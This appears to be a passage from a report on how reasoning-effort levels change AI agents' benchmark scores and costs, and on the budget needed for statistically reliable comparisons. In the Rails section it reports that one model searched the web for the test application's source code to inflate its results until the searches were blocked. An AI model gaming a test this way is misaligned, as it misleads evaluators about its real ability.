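| Claude Sonnet 5 | low, xhigh | 43.8% | 64.2% |
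| GLM-5.2 | high, max | 52.7% | 61.5% |

Chance can't plausibly explain gains of 20 points or more on 113 tasks with four runs each. GLM-5.2's smaller gain is less certain. More effort didn't improve Sol's score on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, but that test was much smaller, so DeepSWE is better evidence of whether effort helps Sol on long software tasks.

### What the same success costs

Effort has a much more consistent effect on cost. Sun and colleagues compared the average cost at each effort level for tasks that a model had solved at every level. Between low and xhigh, the cost on Terminal-Bench rose by a factor of 2.5 for Sol and 3.0 for Sonnet 5, and Sol's cost on SWE-Bench Pro rose from $0.27 to $1.24 per task. On DeepSWE, the cost rose with each increase in effort for all five models. The largest cost ratio in the study was 42 to 1.

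These ratios leave out the tasks that only higher effort solved, so they measure waste on easy work. They also leave out the user's time. If someone earning the average US wage of $33.54 an hour sat idle while the agent wrote, one of those SWE-Bench Pro tasks at xhigh would cost $4.62 instead of $1.24. Many users do other work in the meantime, so the real cost is probably lower.

### Programming tests with repeated runs

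In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) preregistered a test on harder software problems, fixing the tasks, comparisons and statistics before seeing the results. They chose 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose reference fixes change at least two files and 40 lines of code. To leave room for improvement, they required at least one model to solve between 30% and 80% of the tasks at low effort. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then attempted each task once at each of three effort levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

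| Model | Low | High | xhigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 17 solved, $0.75 per success | 18 solved, $1.89 | 16 solved, $3.62 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 solved, $1.76 per success | 19 solved, $2.32 | 17 solved, $3.00 |

The main comparison was between low and xhigh. At xhigh, Sonnet 5 passed six tasks it had failed at low and failed one it had passed, which was not a significant difference by McNemar's test (p = 0.125). In a secondary comparison between low and high, it gained seven tasks and lost none (p = 0.016). The researchers then reran the tasks whose results had differed between effort levels. Only three of Sonnet 5's six gains at xhigh appeared again, and it passed six of its ten rerun tasks at both levels. None of Opus 5's differences appeared again.

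The study supports a gain for Sonnet 5 between low and high effort. It can't show whether xhigh is worse than high, because the two levels differ by only two tasks. It also can't rule out a useful gain for Opus 5, because with 25 tasks, even a model with no losses would have to gain at least six tasks, or 24 points, to reach significance. The failures show one way high effort goes wrong, since all six runs that hit the time limit and all four that delivered no code were at high or xhigh.

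In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, both models solved all eight tasks at low effort, so maximum effort only raised the cost per success, by 1.5 to 2.8 times. They also found that the effort setting barely changed how much seven open-weight models computed when the cloud host Together AI served them. Sun and colleagues used the same host for their open-weight models, but their costs rose with effort, so the setting evidently worked in their study.

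*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026), published on the website of Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building web applications, tested a larger set of models. Each agent attempted 20 requests for new features in an application called Fizzy. It attempted every request three times at its default effort level and three times at the highest level available, for 60 runs per setting.

| Model | Levels | Runs solved, of 60 | Bill | Cost per additional success |
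|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | medium to max | 21 to 32 | $150 to $398 | $23 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | high to max | 19 to 19 | $548 to $1,146 | no gain |
| Claude Opus 5 | high to max | 15 to 19 | $591 to $902 | $78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium to max | 11 to 17 | $45 to $221 | $29 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | medium to max | 0 to 16 | $1.69 to $29 | $1.71 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium to high | 17 to 14 | $175 to $191 | loss |
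| Muse Spark 1.3 | medium to max | 6 to 12 | $158 to $782 | $104 |
| Grok 4.6 | high to xhigh | 9 to 10 | $254 to $395 | $141 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | high to max | 7 to 10 | $23 to $33 | about $3 |

The runs at the highest level cost about $4,100 in total, compared with $2,250 for the default runs. If w is 0.10, as in the earlier examples, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 5.8 points for these 20 requests, so a change has to reach about seven runs to be significant. Astra's gain of 11 runs and Luna's gain of 16 are significant, but the other seven changes could be due to chance. The uncertainty is larger for feature requests in general.

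At medium effort, Luna took 19 steps and about three minutes per run, and never delivered a working feature. At max effort, it took 90 steps, ran the tests five times as often and succeeded about a quarter of the time, at a cost of 49 cents a run. The two Claude models each succeeded in only three more runs than Luna at max effort, and Fable cost about 40 times as much.

Moving to the highest effort level raised reasoning tokens per step by three to eight times for OpenAI's models, but by about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and 3% for Gemini. Part of this difference comes from the defaults, since OpenAI's models started at medium and Claude's at high. Because Gemini's reasoning barely increased, its result shows little about effort. The three runs it lost were on requests it had solved in only two of three attempts at medium, so chance could easily explain the losses.

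DeepSeek 4.1 Flash at first seemed to solve 22 runs at max effort, but in many of them it had searched the web for Fizzy's source code. Kryukov and colleagues blocked these searches and reran the model, and it then solved the 10 runs shown in the table.

*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) found a clearer gain between high and xhigh effort. Agents built the same application, a shared online board where a team can post and move cards during a meeting, 90 times from one detailed specification. A person then checked 14 features and told the agent about any that failed, without suggesting a fix.

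Claude Opus 4.7 passed every check on the first try in 5 of 18 runs at high effort and 16 of 18 at xhigh. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 comparisons. At xhigh, the average number of corrections per run fell from 0.89 to 0.17, and runs cost 9 to 29% more. Most of the difference did not show in the usual score, because a feature that worked after one correction still earned two of its three points, and nearly every run by a frontier model scored 39 to 42 out of 42.

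The 36 runs came from three versions of the set-up: a plain one, one with a tool for testing the application in a browser, and one with a long prompt about visual design. A fourth version, added later, used a one-paragraph design prompt. With that prompt, only one of six runs was perfect at each effort level. Including these runs changes the totals to 6 of 24 at high effort and 17 of 24 at xhigh. The gap is still large, but the benefit of xhigh seems to depend on the prompt. Mehta describes the study as observational because nobody assigned the runs to conditions at random. It also covers only one application, and most of the first-try failures were problems with installing or packaging the software, which may matter less in other work.

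The effort level can also change which programming languages appear to work best for an agent. In an informal test, GPT-5.6 Sol used many languages to write programs that decompress zstd files. At medium effort, languages that check data types while a program runs, such as Python, gave better results for less money than languages that check types beforehand, such as Rust. At Ultra, the setting that adds parallel subagents, that advantage disappeared, and several of the best results came from languages that check types beforehand. In Clojure, 36 of 40 programs failed at least one test at medium effort, compared with 5 of 40 at Ultra. Most Ultra programs scored close to perfect, so the task couldn't rank languages well at that level.

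### Tests outside programming

The largest measured improvement comes from laboratory work. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tests an agent on measuring how well an unknown material conducts and stores heat. The agent designs heating experiments and fits the results with a simulator. On 38 tasks, the agent isn't told that the simulator lacks some of the real physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample.

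The agent reports a 95% range for each property. The score is the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the range misses the true value, both measured on a logarithmic scale. Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, while a narrow but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66.

Weston and colleagues preregistered the prediction that Claude Opus 5.5 would do better at max than at its default, medium.

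| Effort | Score compared with medium (95% interval) | Ranges containing the true value | Typical output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| medium | baseline | 62% | 3,500 |
| high | 2.9 times better (2.1 to 4.2) | 76% | 5,100 |
| xhigh | 28 times better (17 to 46) | 97% | 47,200 |
| max | 23 times better (16 to 33) | 93% | 75,700 |

The prediction held. The lower limit of the interval at max effort was 16, so Opus 5.5 clearly improved on these tasks. Most of the improvement came between high and xhigh effort. The agent named the missing physics in 35% of runs at medium effort and 92% at xhigh.

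The small drop at max was mostly due to a token limit. Of 198 runs at max, 33 reached the limit without submitting an answer. With the limit doubled, 22 of those runs submitted one, and the share of ranges containing the true value rose to 99%. The difference between max and xhigh was then undetectable, although max cost about twice as much.

Other models responded very differently. At max effort, GPT-6 Astra's score was 2.1 times better, Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 7.7 times better and Claude Haiku 5.5's was 11 times better. Three others (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Muse Glimmer 30B and Gemma 4 31B) showed no detectable improvement at their highest settings. Reasoning length alone doesn't explain these differences. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B typically wrote 70,000 tokens per run at its default setting, about as many as Opus 5.5 at max, but its ranges contained the true value only 38% of the time.

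The largest comparison of effort levels by number of tasks is also outside ordinary programming. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-use agents on 600 tasks in which other agents supply outdated or contradictory information. Of ten models, five improved significantly between low and high effort, four didn't change detectably, and one got worse. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13.8% at low effort, 17.0% at medium and 20.8% at high. Claude Opus 5 scored 23.5%, 25.3% and 25.2% at the same three levels, while its cost rose by 42%.

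With 600 tasks, each score has a standard error of 1.4 to 1.8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain Sonnet 5's 7-point gain on these tasks. But the tasks aren't independent, because they come in 60 groups of ten, with shared files and history within each group, and the groups come from 20 basic scenarios. The published standard errors match the formula for independent tasks, so they probably understate the uncertainty in how the models would score on new scenarios.

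Smaller experiments can also detect an effect if it is large enough. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted 20 five-task episodes at each effort level. In the harder of two conditions, it completed 2 episodes at low effort and 18 at high, with almost no change in token cost. But results can also depend on how a tester defines success. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) analyzed 140 runs in which agents built statistical models. Whether more effort improved the models depended on the quality measure, and the clearest effect was on resource use.

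### When more effort seems to hurt

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested agents on nine benchmarks, is the source of an influential claim that more effort makes agents worse. Its abstract reports "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat this in their review of earlier work. The results section makes the weaker claim that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. Even if none of the 21 were ties, 36 fair coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 40% of the time.

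The models are also old, and the higher setting was modest by current standards. Kapoor and colleagues compared no reasoning with high reasoning (a budget of 4,096 tokens) for three Claude models from 2025, and low with high for OpenAI's o4-mini. The results are good evidence that more reasoning didn't reliably help those agents, but they don't show that it usually hurt them.

More effort could plausibly hurt performance in tasks that continue while the model thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested agents on 36 such tasks in the video game League of Legends. GPT-6 Astra solved 9 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5, 4 and 4, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 2, 1 and 0. All three solved fewer tasks at high effort than at low, but the combined totals, 10 at high and 16 at low, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The experiment also didn't separate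 the effect of delay from other effects of reasoning.

The evidence of harm is stronger for two of Google's Flash models. In the study by Lai and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% at low effort to 3.0% at high effort because it reached the step limit. The drop matters to anyone working under the same limit, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned worse.

*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on 200 questions. Each question showed images from inside a simulated piece of equipment, and the model had to work out which outside controls had caused the changes. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. With 200 questions, chance would rarely produce either difference. The paper also reports results for each of the 20 types of equipment. Sol's score fell from 70% to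 50% on one type, but each type had only ten questions, and chance could easily produce a drop of two questions.

### Which patterns hold up

Higher effort sometimes produces large gains, usually where the agent did badly at the lower level and did much more work at the higher one. Luna went from 19 steps to 90 on the Rails requests, and Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as many tokens at xhigh as at medium in the laboratory tasks. Extra work doesn't guarantee a gain, since Fable 5.1 took twice as long at max on the Rails requests and solved no more of them.

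The effects of raising effort near the top level are usually harder to detect. In Sun and colleagues' Terminal-Bench results, only 7 of the 61 additional tasks that the eight models solved at higher effort came from moving from high to the top level, an average gain of 1 point. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, the same step produced 19 of 29 additional tasks, or about 5 points. Run-to-run noise gives these averages margins of error of roughly 3 and 5 points, so the difference between the benchmarks may not be real. Some models' performance does change sharply near the top, as Opus 5.5's did between high and xhigh.

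The effect of more effort depends heavily on the model, and some differences between models recur in unrelated tests. Claude Sonnet 5 gained from more effort on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, the 25 hard bugs and the 600 computer-use tasks. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear gain on the hard bugs, the computer-use tasks or the Rails requests. In Latitude's test, however, it solved one bug only at the three highest effort levels. Users can therefore get some guidance from how the same model responded to effort in other tests, but not from how a different model responded.

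Claims that a model gets worse at its highest effort level are mostly based on differences of a few tasks. Kimi K3 solved seven fewer Terminal-Bench tasks at max than at high, but eight more on the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. Sol lost three Terminal-Bench tasks and Sonnet 5 lost two hard bugs between high and xhigh, and Gemini lost three Rails runs. Identical runs can differ by that much, so none of these drops is a good reason to avoid the higher level, although its price may be.

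## What a reliable comparison costs

The bill for an effort sweep is a product of five numbers:

bill = models × effort levels × tasks × runs per task × average cost per run

Testing three models at five effort levels, with ten runs of each of 100 tasks, takes 15,000 runs. At $2 a run, that costs $30,000. Doubling the number of models, effort levels, tasks or runs per task, or the price per run, doubles the total, so researchers usually cut at least one of them. *Delegent* (2026), which tests a harness that hands some of a leading model's work to smaller models, ran GPT-6.1 Sol at high effort "to keep our experiments affordable".

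The cost of a run includes the model, the computer the agent works on, and the grader. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives examples where the computer or the grader is a large part of the total. In MLE-Bench, agents enter 75 past machine-learning competitions, and one pass takes 1,800 hours on a graphics chip. The chip time costs about $2,700, half of the total for an agent built on OpenAI's o1. In PaperBench, agents reproduce 20 research papers. One pass with o1 costs about $8,000, plus $1,320 for a small model to grade the results. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600, about twice as much as the runs.

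The formula leaves out the cost of work other than the final runs. Sun and colleagues put the cost of their study at about $14,100. About $7,500 paid for the benchmark runs, about $3,900 for having a model label the agents' behavior, and about $2,500 for developing the experiments. Single runs of the agent tasks accounted for 82% of the benchmark cost. An attempt at a mathematics problem cost about 5 cents on average, compared with 65 cents for a Terminal-Bench run. Running each agent task ten times instead of once would have added about $55,000.

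### Why the highest levels dominate the bill

On the DeepSWE tasks that a model solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that raising effort from low to xhigh multiplied the average cost by 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.5 for Terra and 5.2 for Claude Sonnet 5. Input made up 69 to 91% of the cost, and reasoning made up at most 15% where the records showed it separately.

Input costs so much because every call resends the whole history. If each call adds 1,000 tokens to that history, the model processes 465,000 input tokens over 30 calls and 1.83 million over 60. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the input.

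Providers reduce the cost of rereading by caching text the model has already read. According to Artificial Analysis, OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 90% less for tokens it can reuse from the cache. The discount makes long runs much cheaper, but the model still rereads far more text in a long run than in a short one. Cost estimates that ignore caching can be much too high.

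From low to xhigh, Sol's cost grows by an average factor of about 1.6 per level. If that ratio held across all five levels, max would take 41% of the money spent on a sweep, and xhigh and max together would take about two thirds. A tester could save a lot by skipping these two levels, but they are where a user most needs to know whether the extra spending is worthwhile.

### Pricing one comparison in full

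DeepSWE is a convenient example because its developers publish results for every run. According to Epoch AI, the company Datacurve wrote the 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects. Agents work without internet access.

A forum post by the maintainer of the software project Tura, *Should coding-agent benchmarks report task shape, not only aggregate Pass@1?*, reports a pass rate of 69.4% at high effort, at $3.47 per run, and 72.7% at max effort, at $8.39 per run. The model is almost certainly GPT-5.6 Sol, because Together AI's analysis of the published records, *GLM-5.3 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026), reports the same pass rate for Sol at max effort and a cost of $8.37.

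One pass at both effort levels costs 113 × ($3.47 + $8.39), or $1,340. Max effort accounts for 71% of that. Four passes, the number DeepSWE's developers ran, cost about $5,400.

To work out what that achieves, we need the run-to-run variance w and the variance V of the effect across tasks. We can calculate w at max from Together AI's figures. If a run succeeds with probability p, at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 2p − p². Subtracting p leaves p(1 − p), the variance of a single run's result, so w is pass@2 minus pass@1. For Sol at max, that is 81.0% minus 72.3% (counting errors as failures), or 0.087. The calculations below use the illustrative values from the earlier table, w = 0.10 for both levels and V = 0.02.

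With four runs per task, the 3.3-point gap has a standard error of about 2.5 points. Its 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 8.2, so the $5,400 experiment doesn't establish whether max is better. If the true gain is 3.3 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The cost of each additional success is just as uncertain. It is $4.92 / 0.033, or about $149, if the true gain is 3.3 points, and $60 if the gain is 8.2 points. If max doesn't help, the extra spending produces no additional successes.

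Detecting a 3.3-point gain on these exact tasks with 80% power takes about 13 runs per task at each level, which cost $17,400. If w were 0.087 at both levels, 12 runs would be enough and would cost about $16,100. At an average of 19 minutes per run, the 1,469 runs at max would take about 465 hours of agent time, or roughly a day with 20 agents running in parallel.

The cost rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

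| True difference between high and max | Runs per task at each level | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 | $2,700 |
| 5 points | 6 | $8,000 |
| 3.3 points | 13 | $17,400 |
| 2 points | 35 | $46,900 |
| 1 point | 139 | $186,000 |

Apart from rounding up to whole passes, the number of tasks makes no difference to these bills. If the two levels cost c₁ and c₂ per run and the true difference is Δ, then

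bill = 2w × (2.8 / Δ)² × (c₁ + c₂)

A smaller benchmark with the same w needs more runs of each task, so it costs the same. Getting a separate answer for each kind of work therefore costs almost as much as running a separate study for each. The forum post reports that max did worse than high on seven small bug fixes, 57.1% against 64.3%. With four runs per task, that is a difference of two runs out of 28. Detecting a true difference of that size on those seven tasks would take about 45 runs of each task at each level and cost about $3,700 at average prices.

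A claim about similar tasks in general is out of reach with DeepSWE alone. Even with unlimited runs, 113 tasks can't reliably show a difference smaller than 3.7 points. A 3.3-point difference needs at least 144 tasks, and in practice many more:

| Tasks | Runs per task at each level | Cost of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 288 | 10 | $34,200 |
| 504 | 4 | $23,900 |
| 1,584 | 1 | $18,800 |

The last design has the cheapest runs, but it requires writing almost 1,500 more tasks, each with its own grader, which would probably cost far more than the runs.

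The estimate so far covers one model at two effort levels. If each level costs 1.6 times as much as the one below, running all five levels 13 times per task would cost about $30,000. Comparing all ten pairs of levels with the Bonferroni correction would raise the cost to about $50,000, and doing this for three models at similar prices would cost about $150,000.

### How long the result lasts

Artificial Analysis published its first results for GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, 2026, and by late November it had covered the release of GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A gain from effort measured on one model may not hold for a new version, which may differ in training, prices and the amount of reasoning at each effort level. A new harness can also change the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Luna on desktop tasks.

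Tests also change. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. On version 4.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 60. Comparing a new model with an old one on the new version means paying to run the old model again.

This short life makes a careful test a poor investment for many users. On DeepSWE, max costs $4.92 more per task than high. If a $17,400 test persuades a team to switch from max to high, it pays for itself after about 3,500 tasks of similar cost. A team that runs fewer tasks than that before the next model arrives would lose money on the test, even if max turned out to be no better than high.

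### What real evaluations have cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 per run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. An independent study on a similar scale cost $46,000. The tests of agents on Rails feature requests cost about $6,350 in total, but they used only 20 requests.

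Costs for individual agents can be far from the average. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, one pass cost between $4 and $1,600, depending on the model and harness. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* page lists one agent at $585.71 for one pass, or almost $12 per task. The more expensive agents weren't reliably better. In Online Mind2Web, a set of 300 website tasks, one agent solved 40% for $1,577 and another solved 42% for $171.

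Organizations that run independent indexes pay the same costs for each new model. The Decoder put the cost of a full run of the Intelligence Index at $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort. Artificial Analysis also publishes an average cost per task. The table shows figures from summer 2026, including two reported secondhand in the newsletter issue *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* and one that the programmer Simon Willison read from a chart.

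| Model | Cost per index task |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $3.25 in June, $2.75 later |
| Claude Opus 5, max | $2.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, max | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, max | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, max | about $0.03 |

The most expensive model costs about a hundred times as much to test as the cheapest, so the choice of models can affect the total cost more than any decision about tasks or runs.

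Reasoning models were already making benchmarks more expensive to run in 2025. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a summary of TechCrunch reporting, put the cost of running seven popular benchmarks at $2,767 for OpenAI's o1 and $109 for GPT-4o, which doesn't write a reasoning trace. o1 produced eight times as many tokens, and OpenAI also charged more for each one.

### Why the bill is hard to forecast

A tester who knows a model's price per token still doesn't know how many tokens it will use. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models six times on each of 60 competition-mathematics problems. On average, the longest reasoning trace for a problem had 2.6 times as many tokens as the shortest. The highest ratio was 9.7, for GPT-5 Mini, while Gemini 3 Flash's ratio never exceeded 2.0.

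These were single questions, whereas an agent's cost also depends on how many calls it makes. In the flight-delay study, the most expensive of three identical runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest.

Variation between identical runs matters less in a large experiment because it averages out. In the mathematics test, the standard deviation of a problem's token use was 29% of the average. If the cost of agent runs varied by that much, the total cost of the 2,938 runs in the DeepSWE example would vary by less than 1%.

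Estimating the average cost per run before the experiment starts is harder. Some tasks cost many times more than others, and a small pilot may miss the expensive ones. If the standard deviation of cost across tasks equals the average cost, a pilot with 20 random tasks would estimate the average with a standard error of 22%. For the strongest reasoning models, Chen and colleagues found standard deviations of more than twice the average on several benchmarks, which would raise the standard error to about 45%. A forecast of $17,400 could then easily be wrong by $8,000.

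A pilot run is a better guide to cost than list prices are. In 21.8% of 252 comparisons between two models on the same benchmark, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. For example, Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 78% below GPT-5.2's but cost 22% more across nine benchmarks, because it produced far more reasoning. Moon cites a later version of the study, in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons.

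Failures add to the uncertainty about cost. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that failed attempts at software tasks cost more than successful ones, so a model that does worse than expected will probably also cost more than expected. A spending cap on each run would limit the bill but bias the comparison against high effort.

### Why falling prices don't make it cheaper

AI is getting cheaper quickly, which could be a reason to delay a comparison. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combines benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how the cost of running a benchmark changed for models with the same score. For the models that offered the best value, the cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but with only 13 data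 points, the 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which is consistent with no fall in cost.

If prices for software agents fall five- to tenfold per year, the $17,400 comparison might cost $1,700 to $3,500 in a year for a new model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some models are already much cheaper to test. Together AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 vs GPT-5.6 Sol on DeepSWE* (2026) gives DeepSeek's model a pass rate of 62.8% at max effort. Its four passes cost $109, compared with $3,783 for Sol's. DeepSeek's results are noisier, with a w of about 0.16, so detecting a 3.3-point gain would take about 20 runs per task instead of 13, but the whole comparison would still cost about $1,100 or less. Together AI sells access to open-weight models, so it benefits from such comparisons, but the costs come from DeepSWE's published records.

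The savings come from new models that match old ones for less money, and the old models rarely get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a company changed the token price of an existing proprietary model, so someone who waits a year to test GPT-5.6 Sol will probably pay about the same as today. Testing a cheaper model wouldn't show how effort affects Sol, because models respond so differently to effort.

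Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year, although this estimate rests on a handful of record-setting models. They attribute the rise to the best models using much more computation for each further gain. If the price of computation falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much computation, the cost of the best result still rises tenfold. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a benchmark once stayed flat or increased.

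For safety evaluators, waiting has another drawback. Cottier (2025) estimated in the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that a thorough evaluation of AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year. The same capabilities soon become cheap enough for many people to use, including those who would misuse them. Evaluators who want to warn people before that happens have to run their tests while the models are still expensive.

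## Ways to learn more from fewer runs

Most comparisons give every task the same number of runs and record only whether each run passed. Changing either practice can reduce the number of runs needed, but some popular methods for doing so apply to leaderboards and not to comparisons of effort levels.

### Dividing the budget

For a claim about tasks of a given kind, new tasks are better than reruns, but they cost money to write. Suppose that writing a task costs a dollars, and running it once at both effort levels costs c dollars. With w for the run-to-run variance and V for the variance of the effect across tasks, the best number of runs per task at each level is

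K = √( (2w / V) × (a / c) )

One run at high effort and one at max on DeepSWE cost $11.86 together. With the earlier values of w = 0.10 and V = 0.02, a task that costs $100 to write should get about nine runs at each level. If the tester had to write every task, detecting a 3.3-point gain would cost about $63,000 with nine runs per task at each level, compared with $177,000 with one.

The cheaper effort level should also get more runs. If both levels are equally noisy, the best ratio of runs is the square root of the price ratio. When one level costs ten times as much as the other, running the cheaper one about three times as often gives the same precision for 21% less than splitting the runs equally. For high and max effort on DeepSWE, where the prices are closer, the saving is under 5%.

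Repeated runs are most useful on the tasks whose results vary most. If p is the chance that a run succeeds on a task, the error is smallest when the number of runs on that task is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), a rule called Neyman allocation. Nobody knows p in advance, so *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a short pilot on every task and uses the results to divide up the remaining runs.

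They tested this on 107 combinations of model and benchmark. With an average of 8 runs per task, the variance of the score was 12.8% lower than with equal repeats, and with 64 runs it was 33.6% lower. Perfect knowledge of p would have lowered it by about 60%. All the tests used single questions and fairly small models, so the savings for agents are unknown. Most agent studies can afford one to four runs per task, and a pilot would use up most of that budget.

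A careless version of this method gives wrong scores. Suppose a tester runs each task twice, stops if the two results agree, and otherwise runs the task many more times. A task with a 90% chance of success will pass both runs 81% of the time and be scored as 100%. On average, such tasks will appear to pass about 97% of the time. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by giving every task new runs after the pilot and fixing the weight of the pilot results beforehand.

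Testers can also repeat a small sample of tasks to estimate how much uncertainty the skipped runs add. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each, but a limit of 1,100 runs instead of the full 4,400. They run every task once and a random 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs rarely disagree, the skipped runs would probably have agreed too, which justifies a narrower confidence interval. In 15 of 16 cases tested by replaying recorded results, the intervals were narrower than those from 1,100 runs picked at random, by a median of 30.6%. The tester must choose which tasks to repeat before seeing any results, and the interval applies only to those 880 tasks.

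### Which tasks to keep

Tasks that every agent solves, or none does, don't help rank agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) keeps only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier attempts solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks in each of seven agent benchmarks. Agents' rankings on the remaining tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with their rankings on the full benchmarks, and the lowest correlation was 0.87. Random subsets of the same size did worse on average, and the worst had a correlation of 0.54. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, random sets of 39 of the 89 tasks did as well on average as the 39 chosen by difficulty.

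The subsets were much worse at predicting scores than at ranking agents. When Ndzomga tested agents whose harness had not been used to choose the tasks, the best subsets still put 90% of pairs in the right order, but they predicted only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90%. That is good enough for a leaderboard, which mainly needs the order. But a user deciding whether max effort is worth its price needs to know the size of the gain. Two effort levels of one model are also often so close that they could easily be among the 10% of pairs in the wrong order.

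A subset of a benchmark can save money in an effort comparison by leaving out tasks that always pass at both effort levels. A random half saves nothing, because each remaining task then needs twice as many runs. If the 50 tasks missing from the Terminal-Bench subset all passed every time at both levels, the tester would need the same number of runs per task on 56% fewer tasks.

Past pass rates can't guarantee that the missing tasks are like that. A filter based on lower-effort runs would have dropped Latitude's hard bug, which Opus 5 solved only at the three highest effort levels. A benchmark without such tasks would understate how much higher effort can improve results.

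Using the same runs to choose tasks and measure the effect causes the opposite error. Weinberger and Hozez tested whether telling agents to compare several approaches helped them solve coding tasks. On the combinations of task and model that looked hard, with baseline success below 90%, the instruction seemed to raise success from 80.5% to 85.3%. But most of the apparent difficulty was bad luck. When they used one set of runs to pick the hard combinations and another to measure success, the baseline was 98.3% and the gain shrank to 0.4 points.

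Tasks that models always pass can't show an improvement, but a new model that fails one probably has a serious problem. The analytics company Basedash keeps five such tasks in its internal benchmark for this reason.

### Why agents resist shortcuts

Much larger cuts are possible for benchmarks of single questions. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that researchers reduced the computation for HELM, a large collection of language tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. Others used 100 questions to estimate scores on all 14,000 in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with an error of about 2%. For agents, the best savings reported in the article are a factor of 2 to 3.5. Savings are smaller because agent benchmarks have few tasks to begin with, each run is long and noisy, and results depend on the harness as well as the model.

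The reductions also vary between agent benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find how much of a benchmark a tester must run to learn which of two agents would score higher on all of it. A partial run was enough if it gave the wrong answer at most 5% of the time, left at most a quarter of comparisons undecided, and covered every group of tasks, such as each software project. AppWorld, where agents operate everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks and τ-bench 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for the smaller SWE-bench Lite even 95% wasn't enough. Even a partial run that agrees with the full benchmark may not show which agent is better, because the difference between the full scores may itself be noise.

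A tester with no past results can choose tasks by their descriptions. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, sort tasks into categories, for example by software project and length, and take one from each in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks chosen this way cost $47 instead of $225 and gave a score within 0.8 points of the full benchmark's. A random 100 tasks would typically be off by only about 4 points, so the close match may be partly luck. The method had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks they tried.

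Asgari and colleagues also had a language model pick the tasks that looked hardest. The agent failed 53.0% of these, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. This is an efficient way to collect failures for study, but it makes the agent look much worse than it is.

### Scores instead of passes

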